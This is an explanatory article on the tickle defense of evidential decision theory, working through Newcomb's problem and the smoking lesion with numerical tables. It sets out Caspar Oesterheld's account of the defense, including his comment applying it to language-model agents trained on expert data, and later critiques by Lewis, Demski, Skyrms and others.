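# Oesterheld's explanation of the tickle defense of evidential decision theory

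## What problem is the tickle defense meant to solve?

The tickle defense is an argument in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it in the 1980s to defend evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. Critics object that anyone who followed EDT would give up harmless pleasures that happened to be signs of disease. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explained the reply to this objection in a note, *Understanding the Tickle Defense in Decision Theory*. The reply needed explaining because critics can pass over it quickly. For example, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which argues at length for a rival theory, discusses it only in a footnote.

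### Evidential and causal expected utility

EDT's main rival is causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under both theories the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adds up the results. The disagreement is over which probability to use. An evidential decision theorist uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act:

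EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

U is utility, a number for how much the agent wants the outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. P(outcome | act) is how confident the agent would be of the outcome if she learned that she had performed the act. In effect, she ranks each act by how good the news would be that she had performed it.

A causal decision theorist keeps the sum and changes the probability:

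EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To find P(outcome | do(act)), the agent fixes the act in her causal model of the world, recalculates the probabilities of its effects, and leaves everything else unchanged. The calculation therefore ignores any evidence the act would have given about its own causes. Causal decision theorists have other formulations, but they all give the same answers for the problems below.

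Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had picked up the $1 and nothing else had changed, she would just be poorer. They conclude that conditional probabilities are the wrong guide to action. However, if the agent has already looked around and seen that there is no stranger, picking up the $1 is no longer evidence of one, and the two calculations give the same result.

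Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) agree on most everyday choices, since most acts are evidence only about their own effects. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Oesterheld (2017), in *A comprehensive list of decision theories*, a catalogue on his blog, names CDT and EDT as the two main competitors and dates their dispute to 1969, the year the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle known as Newcomb's problem.

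### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. The predictor has been right 99 percent of the time. It has now left, so nothing can change what is in the boxes.

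If the agent follows EDT, she takes one box. Given that she takes only the opaque box, it is 99 percent likely to be full, so the act is worth $990,000. Given that she takes both, the opaque box is 1 percent likely to be full, so the act is worth $11,000. If she follows CDT, she takes both. Her choice cannot affect p, her probability that the million is there, so taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

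The conflict arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. With these sums of money, EDT favors taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this to describe versions that someone could stage today, and argues that the rational choice in those versions is to take both boxes. He also notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. One-boxers point out that they tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that a rational person is not to blame for finding the box empty.

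So the theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, but their disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Some philosophers also doubt that the problem has much bearing on real choices. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, who regards the situation as science fiction. A critic of EDT needs a case with the same structure but no mysterious predictor, and with an answer that hardly anyone would dispute.

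### The smoking lesion problem

In medical Newcomb problems, a bodily condition replaces the predictor. The condition causes both an act and a bad outcome, but the act does not cause the outcome. The most famous example is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980).

The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Smokers there still get lung cancer more often than other people, but only because a hidden lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers and nonsmokers get cancer at the same rate, and the same is true among people without it. The agent knows all this but can't tell directly whether she has the lesion. She would get a little enjoyment from smoking, but she cares much more about avoiding cancer. She has to decide whether to smoke.

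Some authors replace the lesion with a gene, which makes no difference to the argument. *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, describes the example as needlessly confusing because smoking really does cause cancer. The reader has to set aside the real facts and reason from the imaginary ones.

Some numbers make the conflict exact. Suppose that 20 percent of people have the lesion. An urge to smoke occurs in 90 percent of those who have it and in 10 percent of those who don't. People with the urge smoke 80 percent of the time, and people without it 10 percent of the time. Cancer strikes 80 percent of people with the lesion and 10 percent of the rest. Smoking is worth +1 to the agent and cancer −100. In a population of 1,000 the figures work out like this:

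| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Feel the urge | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Smoke | 146 | 136 | 282 |
| Abstain | 54 | 664 | 718 |
| Get cancer | 160 | 80 | 240 |

Of the people with the urge, 80 percent smoke, compared with 10 percent of those without it. Among people with the lesion, 180 have the urge and 20 don't, so 144 + 2 = 146 smoke. Among people without the lesion, 80 have the urge and 720 don't, so 64 + 72 = 136 smoke.

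Now suppose the agent applies EDT with these population figures and puts in nothing about herself. Of the 282 smokers, 146 have the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke) is about 0.52. Of the 718 abstainers, 54 have it, so P(lesion | abstain) is about 0.075. The probability of cancer is then about 0.46 given that she smokes and about 0.15 given that she abstains. Her two options score as follows:

EU(smoke) ≈ 1 − 46.2 = −45.2

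EU(abstain) ≈ −15.3

She abstains, and it isn't close. She would still abstain if smoking gave her thirty times as much pleasure.

Under CDT, her probability of having the lesion stays at 0.2 whether or not she smokes, because smoking does not cause lesions. Her probability of cancer also stays at 0.24. Smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 24 = −23 and abstaining has one of −24, so she smokes. The difference of 1 comes from the pleasure of smoking, and it would be the same however common the lesion was.

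### Why abstaining looks like a mistake

Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the case in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He writes of abstaining that "almost everyone agrees that this is the wrong advice."

The agent's chance of cancer is 80 percent if she has the lesion and 10 percent if she doesn't, whether or not she smokes. In both cases, smoking leaves her better off by 1. A doctor who had seen her scan and wanted only what is good for her would tell her to smoke, whatever the scan showed, and the agent knows this before she decides.

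If all 1,000 people in the population abstained, 240 of them would still get cancer, and 282 would have given up something they enjoyed. This makes the smoking lesion worse for EDT than Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers can defend their choice by pointing to their winnings, since the predictor fills the boxes of people it expects to take one box. Abstaining brings no such gain. Abstainers in the table do get less cancer than smokers, but that is because fewer of them had the lesion.

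Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a thought experiment about binding oneself in advance. A follower of CDT would sign a contract to take one box if she were offered it before the predictor made the forecast, because signing would cause the million to be in the box. She would refuse a contract never to smoke, even if she were offered it before any cancer had spread, because signing would do nothing for her health.

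In 1981 David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, made the general objection that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. The abstainer arranges to receive a comforting sign without changing the condition behind it.

The smoking case also matters for the argument about Newcomb's problem. In both problems, something the agent can no longer affect settles whether she gets the large prize, and she then decides whether to take a small sure one. As Yudkowsky and Soares relate, Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must therefore either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain. Causal decision theorists say that abstaining is plainly irrational, so taking one box is irrational too, however well it pays.

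Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that analogy, and they designed their own functional decision theory to take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the smoking lesion. They too count the smoking lesion against EDT, as evidence of a defect that doesn't depend on anyone's view of Newcomb's problem. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem therefore raise the same objection to EDT, which is a good part of why the smoking lesion is regarded as a refutation.

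A defender of EDT could accept the conclusion and abstain, as a few people do. Eells instead denied that a rational agent who follows EDT would abstain.

### Are these the right probabilities?

The figure of 0.52 is right for someone who picks a smoker at random from the 1,000 and knows nothing else about that person. An insurer might be in that position. But the agent is deciding about herself, and she may know much more.

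In setting out the conditions for Newcomb's problem, Neal distinguishes the probabilities of an outside observer, who relies on frequencies in past cases, from those of the participant, who should take account of everything she knows, even a headache or a first leaning toward one box. For the problem to work as intended, he has to stipulate that none of this private knowledge changes the probability she should assign, given her choice, to the prediction being correct. The usual statements of the smoking lesion problem don't include this stipulation. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent cannot observe the lesion, but the lesion works by making people love smoking, and a person can often tell whether she would love to smoke.

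Other versions have the same gap. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), a mathematical treatment of several decision problems, models a gene that causes cancer and a desire to smoke. The paper points out that the link from the desire to actual smoking is only implicit in the problem. The verdict that an EDT agent should refrain relies on that link. In the numbers above, the lesion also affects smoking only through the urge, since people with the urge smoke 80 percent of the time whether or not they have the lesion.

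The agent can also take her urge into account without amending EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's full statement of the theory, the probability in the sum is conditional on both the act and whatever the agent has observed. The calculation that ended in −45.2 and −15.3 included no observations. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the tickle defense as the idea that sophisticated decision makers can break the correlation between their acts and the state of the world by introspecting their own beliefs and desires. An agent who has noticed whether she has an urge to smoke already has some evidence about the lesion before she chooses. The defense has to answer whether smoking would then give her any more evidence.

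## How does the tickle defense work, and how does Oesterheld explain it?

In the example above, smoking would give her no further evidence. Suppose the agent notices an urge to smoke. Of the 260 people in the population who feel the urge, 180 have the lesion, so her probability of having it rises from 0.2 to about 0.69. She gets this bad news before she has decided anything. To find out whether smoking would add to it, she can divide the population by urge as well as by choice:

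| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Total | P(lesion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smoke | 144 | 64 | 208 | 0.69 |
| Urge, abstain | 36 | 16 | 52 | 0.69 |
| No urge, smoke | 2 | 72 | 74 | 0.03 |
| No urge, abstain | 18 | 648 | 666 | 0.03 |

Among people with the urge, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often. Her probability of having it is therefore 0.69 given either choice, and her probability of cancer is 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.585. Her options now score as follows:

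EU(smoke) ≈ 1 − 58.5 = −57.5

EU(abstain) ≈ −58.5

She smokes, because smoking scores higher than not smoking by 1, the value of the pleasure it gives her. The margin was the same under CDT. If she had looked for an urge and found none, smoking would have scored about −10.9 and not smoking about −11.9, so she would still have smoked, provided she expected to enjoy it as much.

Paying attention to her urge didn't make her worse off, even though the score for abstaining fell from −15.3 in the earlier calculation to −58.5. The −15.3 was the average prospect of all 718 abstainers, and 666 of them never felt the urge. She does feel it, so by abstaining she would join only the 52 who felt the urge and resisted it. Their cancer rate is the same as that of the 208 who gave in.

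### Tickles and screening off

In this literature, a tickle is an urge or other inner sign that the agent can notice before choosing and that is evidence about the hidden cause. Huttegger illustrates the idea with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger if the predictor has put the million in the box, and feels nothing otherwise. Once she has checked for the tickle, she knows whether the million is in the box, so her choice is no longer evidence about it.

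The technical term for this is screening off. A fact T screens off A from B when, once T is known, learning A no longer changes the probability of B. In the smoking case the urge screens off the choice from the lesion. Bayes' theorem gives the reason:

P(lesion | smoke, urge) = P(lesion | urge) × P(smoke | lesion, urge) / P(smoke | urge)

People with the urge smoke 80 percent of the time, and so do people with both the urge and the lesion. The last two terms are therefore both 0.8, so they cancel and the probability of having the lesion stays at 0.69.

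Huttegger's tickle is a perfect signal of the lesion. Neal also describes the defense in terms of certainty, saying that once the agent recognizes the tickle, she is no longer uncertain whether she has the lesion, so her choice can't be evidence of it. Certainty is sufficient, but the defense also works with much weaker evidence. In the table, 31 percent of the people with the urge don't have the lesion, yet the urge still completely screens off smoking from the lesion. Suppose the urge were a poor symptom, occurring in 60 percent of people with the lesion and 40 percent of people without it. Noticing it would then raise her probability of having the lesion only from 0.2 to 0.27. Smoking would still be no further evidence of the lesion, as long as the lesion could affect her choice only through the urge.

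### Eells's argument

The numbers above have that condition built in. Eells needed a reason to think that it holds for rational agents generally, and he gave one in an article in 1981 and a book, *Rational Decision and Causality*, in 1982. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes the mistake he wanted to correct. A naive follower of EDT learns that a hidden condition causes both an act and an outcome, and infers that the outcome depends on the act. Applied to the smoking lesion, Eells's argument goes like this:

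1. The lesion affects a rational agent's choice only by affecting her beliefs and desires.
2. The agent believes this about the lesion.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Given what she knows, then, her choice is no evidence about the lesion.
5. Smoking does not cause cancer, so her choice is no evidence about cancer either.
6. She would enjoy smoking, so under EDT smoking has the higher expected utility.

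Khan puts the middle of the argument into symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause (here the lesion), A the act, and S the state of the world she cares about (here cancer). If the cause works only through beliefs and desires, then

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

In words, two people with the same beliefs and desires are equally likely to smoke even if only one of them has the lesion. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires gives T a probability of 1, so T drops out:

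P(A | C) = P(A | not-C)

Independence runs in both directions. If the lesion makes no difference to the probability of smoking, smoking makes no difference to the probability of the lesion:

P(C | A) = P(C | not-A)

And since the act was evidence about cancer only by being evidence about the lesion,

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

The final equation also depends on the stipulation that smoking is harmless. Suppose smoking raised the risk of cancer by two percentage points. This would lower the agent's expected utility by 2, while the pleasure of smoking would add only 1, so she would abstain under both EDT and CDT. Knowing her urge removes only the evidence that smoking gives about the lesion, so the effects of smoking still count.

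In decision theory, a rational choice follows from the agent's beliefs (her probabilities), her desires (her utilities), and the rule she uses to combine them, so a hidden cause such as the lesion can influence her choice only through these. Eells assumed, in a passage that Huttegger quotes, that such a cause leads a rational person to the act by giving her beliefs and desires according to which the act is best.

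The lesion might instead change the rule. Khan quotes Eells's answer that the agent believes the causes of her rationality, her "training, genetic make-up, and so on", will overwhelm any influence the lesion has on how she reasons. That is plausible for a lesion that makes people like tobacco. It's less obvious for a lesion that impairs reasoning, and much of the later criticism starts from this second case.

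Eells also assumed that the agent believes this about the lesion, because the EDT formula uses her own probabilities. If she believes the lesion works only through desire, she will calculate −57.5 and −58.5 even if she is wrong. If she suspects it also works in some way she can't detect, she may still treat smoking as a bad sign.

The premise about self-knowledge requires more than it first seems to. An agent who calculates an expected utility has to put in her probabilities and utilities, so in some sense she has them available, but she also has to recognize them as hers and treat them as evidence. Huttegger describes Eells's agent as someone who reflects on her attitudes and endorses them, rather than acting on them blindly. A person who lights a cigarette out of habit may not meet that standard. In Eells's general version, the agent doesn't need to feel anything like an urge, because her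 knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which the literature calls a metatickle, takes the urge's place.

The tickle defense doesn't turn EDT into CDT. Neal, who favors CDT, accepts that it justifies smoking under EDT without referring to causation. The reason to think the urge screens off the choice is causal, but the agent doesn't need to know that reason. An agent who had only the table's four rows and didn't know what caused what would get the same answer.

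### Why the population figures mislead

Smoking and the lesion are correlated in the population because 208 of the 282 smokers feel the urge, while only 52 of the 718 abstainers do. Among people with the same urges, the correlation disappears.

The motive for abstaining therefore matters. Most people who abstain do so because they have no desire to smoke, and lacking that desire is evidence that they don't have the lesion. An agent who wants to smoke but abstains because of a calculation doesn't have this evidence.

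*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how to estimate the probabilities EDT requires without running an experiment. An observer watches similar agents face the same decision and records what they observed, what they chose and how well they did. A survey that records only smoking and cancer leaves out what people observed, so its figures don't apply to an agent who has noticed an urge to smoke.

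The same paper draws decision problems as graphs, with arrows from causes to effects. In the graph of the smoking lesion, one path runs from the choice back to the urge, back again to the lesion, and forward to cancer. An agent who has observed nothing can draw inferences along the whole path, but observing the urge blocks it. MacDermott and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The agent sees whether the million is present, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and under EDT she takes both boxes. In the smoking lesion she doesn't see the lesion itself, but observing the urge has the same effect.

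*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) suggests another way to put the point. It shows that an agent who learns by repeating what has worked well ends up following EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, smokers and abstainers who have the urge to smoke get cancer at the same rate, and the smokers also had the pleasure of smoking. An agent with the urge who learned from cases like her own would therefore learn to smoke, even though abstaining seems to have worked well in the population as a whole, where abstainers get less cancer.

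### Oesterheld's note and his comment on language models

MacDermott and colleagues cite Oesterheld's note on the tickle defense, which they date to 2018, when they describe the smoking lesion as one of the problems that philosophers consider "questionably well-defined". The tickle defense gives a good reason for that doubt. The objection to EDT requires an agent who follows EDT and for whom smoking is evidence of the lesion. If the lesion works through desire and the agent knows her desires, smoking is not evidence of the lesion for her. To keep the objection, a critic has to add that she doesn't know her desires, or that the lesion affects her choice in some other way.

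Oesterheld also discussed the defense in a June 2023 comment on *language models can be utility maximising agents*, an Alignment Forum post. The comment is about AI systems and doesn't set out Eells's premises, so its argument is not the same as the note's. Oesterheld uses a simple example in the comment to explain what he thinks goes wrong in cases like the smoking lesion.

The post describes a way to turn a language model into an agent. Developers train the model on records of actions, the situations that followed, and the rewards. The model then predicts the total future reward for each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest prediction. Oesterheld agrees that this seems to be an EDT agent, because it maximizes E[utility | action], the expected utility given the action. He thinks the problems that can arise generally stem from the source of those predictions.

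One of Oesterheld's examples is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The agent then always takes the $5, so it never sees the result that would correct the prediction. In ordinary problems, the standard remedy is to have the agent try all its actions at random during training.

In the example closest to the smoking lesion, sick people go to the doctor and healthy people mostly don't. Someone who knows this but hasn't checked how healthy she is decides to stay home to gain evidence that she is healthy.

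Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are sick, and 90 of them see a doctor, along with 18 of the 900 healthy people. A person in the waiting room is then 83 percent likely to be sick, and a person at home about 1 percent likely. Both figures apply to people who decided by how they felt. The woman who stays at home to get evidence that she is healthy did not decide that way, so her chance of being sick is still 10 percent.

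Oesterheld says her mistake is arguably to use a prediction rule "out of distribution", meaning outside the conditions in which she learned it. The rule is based on people who look at whether they are sick, but she applies it to someone who doesn't. The naive smoker makes a similar mistake when she takes a figure from people in general, whose urges she doesn't know, and applies it to herself.

The smoker has noticed her urge, and the urge screens off her choice from the lesion. The woman who stays at home has noticed nothing about her health, so she has no tickle in the ordinary sense, but she knows that her choice was not a response to any symptoms. Both women know what their choices are based on, so neither learns anything about her body from her choice. If the woman at home did check how she felt, her symptoms would play the same role as the urge, and bad symptoms would give her a good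 reason to see the doctor.

### Learning from a better-informed expert

The post also discusses a problem raised by a paper from the AI company DeepMind, and Oesterheld applies the same diagnosis to it. Developers train a model to predict utility from an expert's actions. The expert can see some fact X and chooses the action that suits it. Someone who can't see X then uses the model to choose an action.

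Suppose an expert bets on races between two horses, a favorite and an outsider that wins 5 percent of the time. A winning bet pays $50 on the outsider and $10 on the favorite, and a losing bet pays nothing. The expert always knows which horse will win, so in the expert's records every bet on the outsider has paid $50 and every bet on the favorite has paid $10. A model trained on these records will predict that the outsider is the better bet. But for someone who doesn't know the winner, a bet on the outsider is worth $2.50 on average and a bet on the favorite $9.50.

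The error comes from the probability of X. In the expert's records the action is excellent evidence about X, since the expert acted on it. The model's predictions therefore use

P(X, utility | action) = P(X | action) × P(utility | action, X)

The uninformed bettor chooses independently of X. Her new distribution, which Oesterheld writes as P′, should be

P′(X, utility | action) = P(X) × P(utility | action, X)

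Only the first factor on the right has changed. To use the second formula, she also has to know what happens when the action doesn't suit X, for instance that a losing bet pays nothing. She can't learn this from the expert's records because the expert never loses, so Oesterheld assumes she is told it separately.

The DeepMind paper constructs the corrected predictor with Pearl's do operator, which is the tool of CDT. Oesterheld points out that in this problem the operator gives the same distribution as P′. He takes the paper to claim that constructing the predictor requires causal reasoning, and he disagrees. It's enough to know that the new agent chooses independently of X. Someone who knows that can maximize ordinary conditional expected utility, and will bet on the favorite.

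Oesterheld acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could say CDT exists to deal with cases of this kind. He replies, as he would to the usual smoking lesion, that the tickle defense already leads EDT, if "applied properly", to the right choice, so EDT needs no repair. He sees the do operator as a concise way to specify the new situation, and thinks someone can use it this way without accepting CDT.

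The same diagnosis applies to text that a language model has written itself. The model learns to continue human writing. If it has produced nine words that only an expert confident of some claim would write, it may continue as such an expert would, although the words came from the model and are no sign of expertise. The DeepMind paper offers this as an explanation of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. Oesterheld is not sure that the explanation is right and thinks it needs more evidence. The paper's remedy is to have the model write some text, ask a human for the next word, and train the model to predict that word. Oesterheld sees nothing especially causal in this either, since the developers are collecting data under the conditions in which the model will be used.

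Oesterheld's argument depends on the new agent's choice being independent of the hidden fact. This is easy to accept in the betting example, because the bettor has no access to the expert's information. It's also easy to accept for the woman who decides about the doctor without considering how she feels. Oesterheld counts problems like hers among the least challenging medical Newcomb problems.

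## When does the defense fail?

A medical Newcomb problem becomes harder when the lesion influences the choice in a way the agent can't notice. Take the 260 people who feel the urge to smoke, 180 of whom have the lesion, but now suppose that 90 percent of those with the lesion smoke and only 60 percent of those without it:

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Total | P(lesion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
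| Urge, smoke | 162 | 48 | 210 | 0.77 |
| Urge, abstain | 18 | 32 | 50 | 0.36 |

An agent who feels the urge and knows these figures learns something further from her choice. Her probability of cancer is about 0.64 if she smokes and 0.35 if she abstains, so her options score as follows:

EU(smoke) ≈ 1 − 64.0 = −63.0

EU(abstain) ≈ −35.2

Under EDT she abstains, even though she has paid full attention to her urge. She still smokes under CDT, because smoking has no effect on the lesion, so the original objection to EDT applies again.

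A much weaker hidden influence would have the same result. The lesion raises the risk of cancer by 70 percentage points, so every point that smoking adds to her probability of having the lesion lowers smoking's score by 0.7. An increase of 1.4 points in that probability cancels the pleasure of smoking. She would abstain if 82 percent of people with the lesion smoked, compared with 80 percent of those without it. She would also abstain if she thought there was a 5 percent chance that the figures were 90 and 60, and a 95 percent chance that both were 80. Eells assumed that the agent believes the lesion works only through her beliefs and desires. Because the harm of cancer so outweighs the pleasure of smoking, she has to be nearly certain of this for the defense to succeed.

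### Agents who don't fully know themselves

David Lewis objected in 1981 that the defense covers too few people. He accepted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind completely could not face a Newcomb problem. But something besides beliefs and desires may influence an ordinary person's choice, or she may not know how strong her desires are until she sees what she does. Lewis thought decision theory should be able to advise such a person too.

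Suppose two people both describe their urge as moderate, but the one with the lesion has a slightly stronger craving than she realizes. Giving in is then evidence that her craving is stronger than she reported, and so that she has the lesion, which makes smoking bad news again. Eells saw this difficulty, and Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes him as saying that a decision theory should be "applicable to less sophisticated agents." According to the abstract of *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2023) on PhilPeople, nobody is perfectly reliable at identifying their own credences and utilities. If so, Lewis's objection applies to everyone to some degree.

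A defender of EDT can reply that an influence that bypasses beliefs and desires doesn't produce a choice. If the lesion makes someone's hand reach for a cigarette, she can't use any decision theory to guide the movement. This reply covers reflexes, but not the person who misjudges her craving, because she does act on her desires. The defender might add that someone who doesn't know her own utilities can't calculate expected utility, so she isn't following EDT.

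Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, built a case to which this last reply doesn't apply. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (a steelman is the strongest version of an argument), a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind likes smoking and values it at +10, and the other values it at −1 because of the expense. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that uses its utility function to score its options. The belief module has no access to the utility function or the scoring, so a robot can calculate expected utilities without knowing which kind it is. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to find and destroy every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values its own destruction at −100.

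A robot that likes smoking and follows EDT would abstain if every robot of its kind smoked and no others did, because smoking would then mean certain destruction and score −90, against 0 for abstaining. It would smoke if robots smoked only in rare random experiments, because smoking would then be no evidence of anything and would score −40, against −50 for abstaining. The population settles between these two patterns. According to a formula a reader worked out in the comments, the robots that like smoking end up smoking 1.5 times as often as the random experiments alone would make them. If each robot experiments 1 percent of the time, they smoke 1.5 percent of the time and miss nearly all the pleasure. Robots that like smoking and follow CDT always smoke, and the hunter destroys them no more often than the EDT robots.

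Demski concedes that this is "simply a bad agent design", though he thinks it is a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. As a general explanation, he suggests that EDT and CDT would agree for an agent that could take account of every input to its decision. When an input is hidden, the agent's act becomes evidence about it. CDT prevents the resulting mistake by cutting the link that knowledge of the input would have screened off. Demski offers this as a plausible idea that someone might be able to prove.

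Another reader replied with a case in which the same ignorance misleads CDT. The robots no longer mind being destroyed. For a robot that likes smoking, smoking is worth +10 if the hunter is coming and −90 if not, because the robot will then live to be sick. For the other kind of robot, smoking is always worth −100. Abstaining is worth 0 for both kinds. A robot that likes smoking and follows CDT gives the hunter a 50 percent chance of coming, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. But the hunter is certain to come for it, so it would have gained 10 by smoking. If it follows EDT instead, it reasons that only a robot that likes smoking would choose to smoke, so the hunter must be coming, and it smokes.

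This reader traces the trouble to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. The robot is unsure which kind it is when it assigns probabilities, but it scores every outcome with the utilities of the kind it actually is. If it scored the possibility of being each kind with that kind's utilities, it would learn nothing about itself from its act. A third reader defends CDT's answer, arguing that a robot with no access to its own type is right not to gamble. A human in its place might notice a warm feeling at the thought of smoking and learn from it, and that feeling would effectively be a tickle. The robots therefore make a weak case against EDT. Lewis's objection is harder to dismiss because many real people misjudge their cravings.

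### A lesion that changes how people decide

The lesion might also affect how a person reasons, although Eells held that a rational agent would expect any such influence to be negligible. For example, the lesion might make people more likely to find arguments for smoking convincing. Suppose two people have the same urge and understand the problem equally well, but only one concludes that she should smoke. Her conclusion is evidence of the lesion, even given her urge. Knowing that she follows EDT doesn't help her much, because she doesn't yet know where her reasoning will lead.

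Johannes Treutlein and Oesterheld placed the same limit on the defense in 2018. They argued, much as Eells had, that a problem in which the common cause affects only beliefs and desires is incoherent, because it stipulates a correlation that an agent who follows EDT would not find in her own case. Their argument does not cover causes that affect her decision algorithm.

Arif Ahmed replies in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that a lesion of that kind is implausible. The smoking lesion is supposed to be a realistic alternative to Newcomb's problem, and real conditions like this act through desire. Smoking, for example, is thought to strengthen the desire to smoke by acting on the brain's reward pathway. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2010 about a gene that supposedly causes both throat abscesses and gum chewing. If the gene worked by making people read a new medical study and then decide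 to chew gum, evolution would have had to adapt it to a study that had only just appeared.

The defense may fail even if such an influence is implausible. At the stakes used above, a 5 percent suspicion of a strong hidden influence made the agent abstain, and the calculation is the same whether that influence works on her cravings or her reasoning. Ahmed is aware of this and, for his own examples, works out how confident the agent has to be.

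A critic can stipulate that the lesion does control reasoning, but this weakens the case against EDT. Smoking seemed obviously right when the lesion was an ordinary medical condition that gave people a taste for tobacco. A lesion that determines what a person concludes after careful thought plays much the same role as Newcomb's predictor, and people disagree about what to do when facing the predictor.

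### Does the defense rescue EDT or only remove an example?

If the agent can notice her urge, and the lesion affects her choice only through it, EDT and CDT both recommend smoking, so the case doesn't test one against the other. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* retracts an earlier use of the case as an example of EDT failing, and suggests finding a different one. Demski also calls the standard problem ill-posed, for a slightly different reason. The problem assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often than others, but there would be no such difference if everyone followed EDT and it led them to abstain, as its critics expect.

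None of this shows that EDT is correct. *Is EDT correct?* describes an attempt to construct a case in which EDT makes the wrong decision even when the tickle defense is taken into account. In that case, a law of physics affects both whether an agent chews gum and how many planets there are. The attempt fails, but this is only weak evidence that nobody could construct a successful counterexample.

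Demski had long thought that the main effective argument against EDT was a different case, XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. She then gets a letter demanding $1,000 from an honest and very accurate predictor, who explains that it sent the letter only because either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Paying would therefore be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so under EDT she pays, even though the money does nothing about termites. Noticing an urge wouldn't help her, because the predictor sent the letter based on a prediction of what she would finally do. Demski adds that an EDT agent who chose a policy before any letter arrived would decide not to pay, so he doesn't count the case as a reason to prefer CDT.

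In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that Lewis was right to accuse EDT of managing the news, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, since several rival theories agree with EDT about that problem. Neal quotes a challenge from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez to fully describe a problem and explain how a rational person could have the probabilities it requires. Neal answers with versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. In *Tickles, iteration, and habits*, Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear (2026) observe that concrete instances of Newcomb's problem have messy features that complicate the analysis, and they examine what EDT, CDT and functional decision theory recommend in different variations.

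Still, EDT gains more from the loss of the smoking lesion than it would from the loss of most counterexamples, because the verdict against EDT in that case seemed to need no argument. A critic who turns to a case with a predictor or a blackmailer has to argue that EDT gets it wrong.

### Deliberation as a source of evidence

Eells had a further answer to hidden influences. In a 1984 article he described an agent who calculates her expected utilities, notices which way she is leaning, treats the leaning as evidence, and calculates again, repeating this until nothing changes. An influence she could not detect as an urge might still show up in her leaning, and she could then account for it before acting. Eells argued that by the end her choice would give her no further evidence about anything it didn't cause. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, also held that the beliefs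 and desires that count are those the agent has at the end of deliberation. Huttegger objects that neither of them properly explained how deliberation reaches that point.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled the process and used the model against the defense. He applied it to Newcomb's problem, but it works the same way for the agent whose probability of having the lesion was 0.77 if she smoked and 0.36 if she abstained. Abstaining scores higher at first, so she leans toward it, and that leaning is already evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. As she becomes surer that she will abstain, the act itself provides less further evidence, and the gap between the two probabilities shrinks from its original 41 percentage points. If she became completely certain, the gap would disappear and smoking would again score higher by 1.

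She never becomes certain. In Skyrms's model, as Khan sets it out, the probability that the agent will choose an act rises while that act has the higher expected utility and stops changing when both acts have equal expected utility. Here that happens when the gap has shrunk to 1.4 points. By then she is almost sure that she will abstain, and she has no reason to move further toward either act. But if she had begun almost sure that she would smoke, the gap could have been below 1.4 points from the start, and she would have gone on to smoke. So, contrary to what Eells promised, two agents with the same desires and evidence can make opposite choices.

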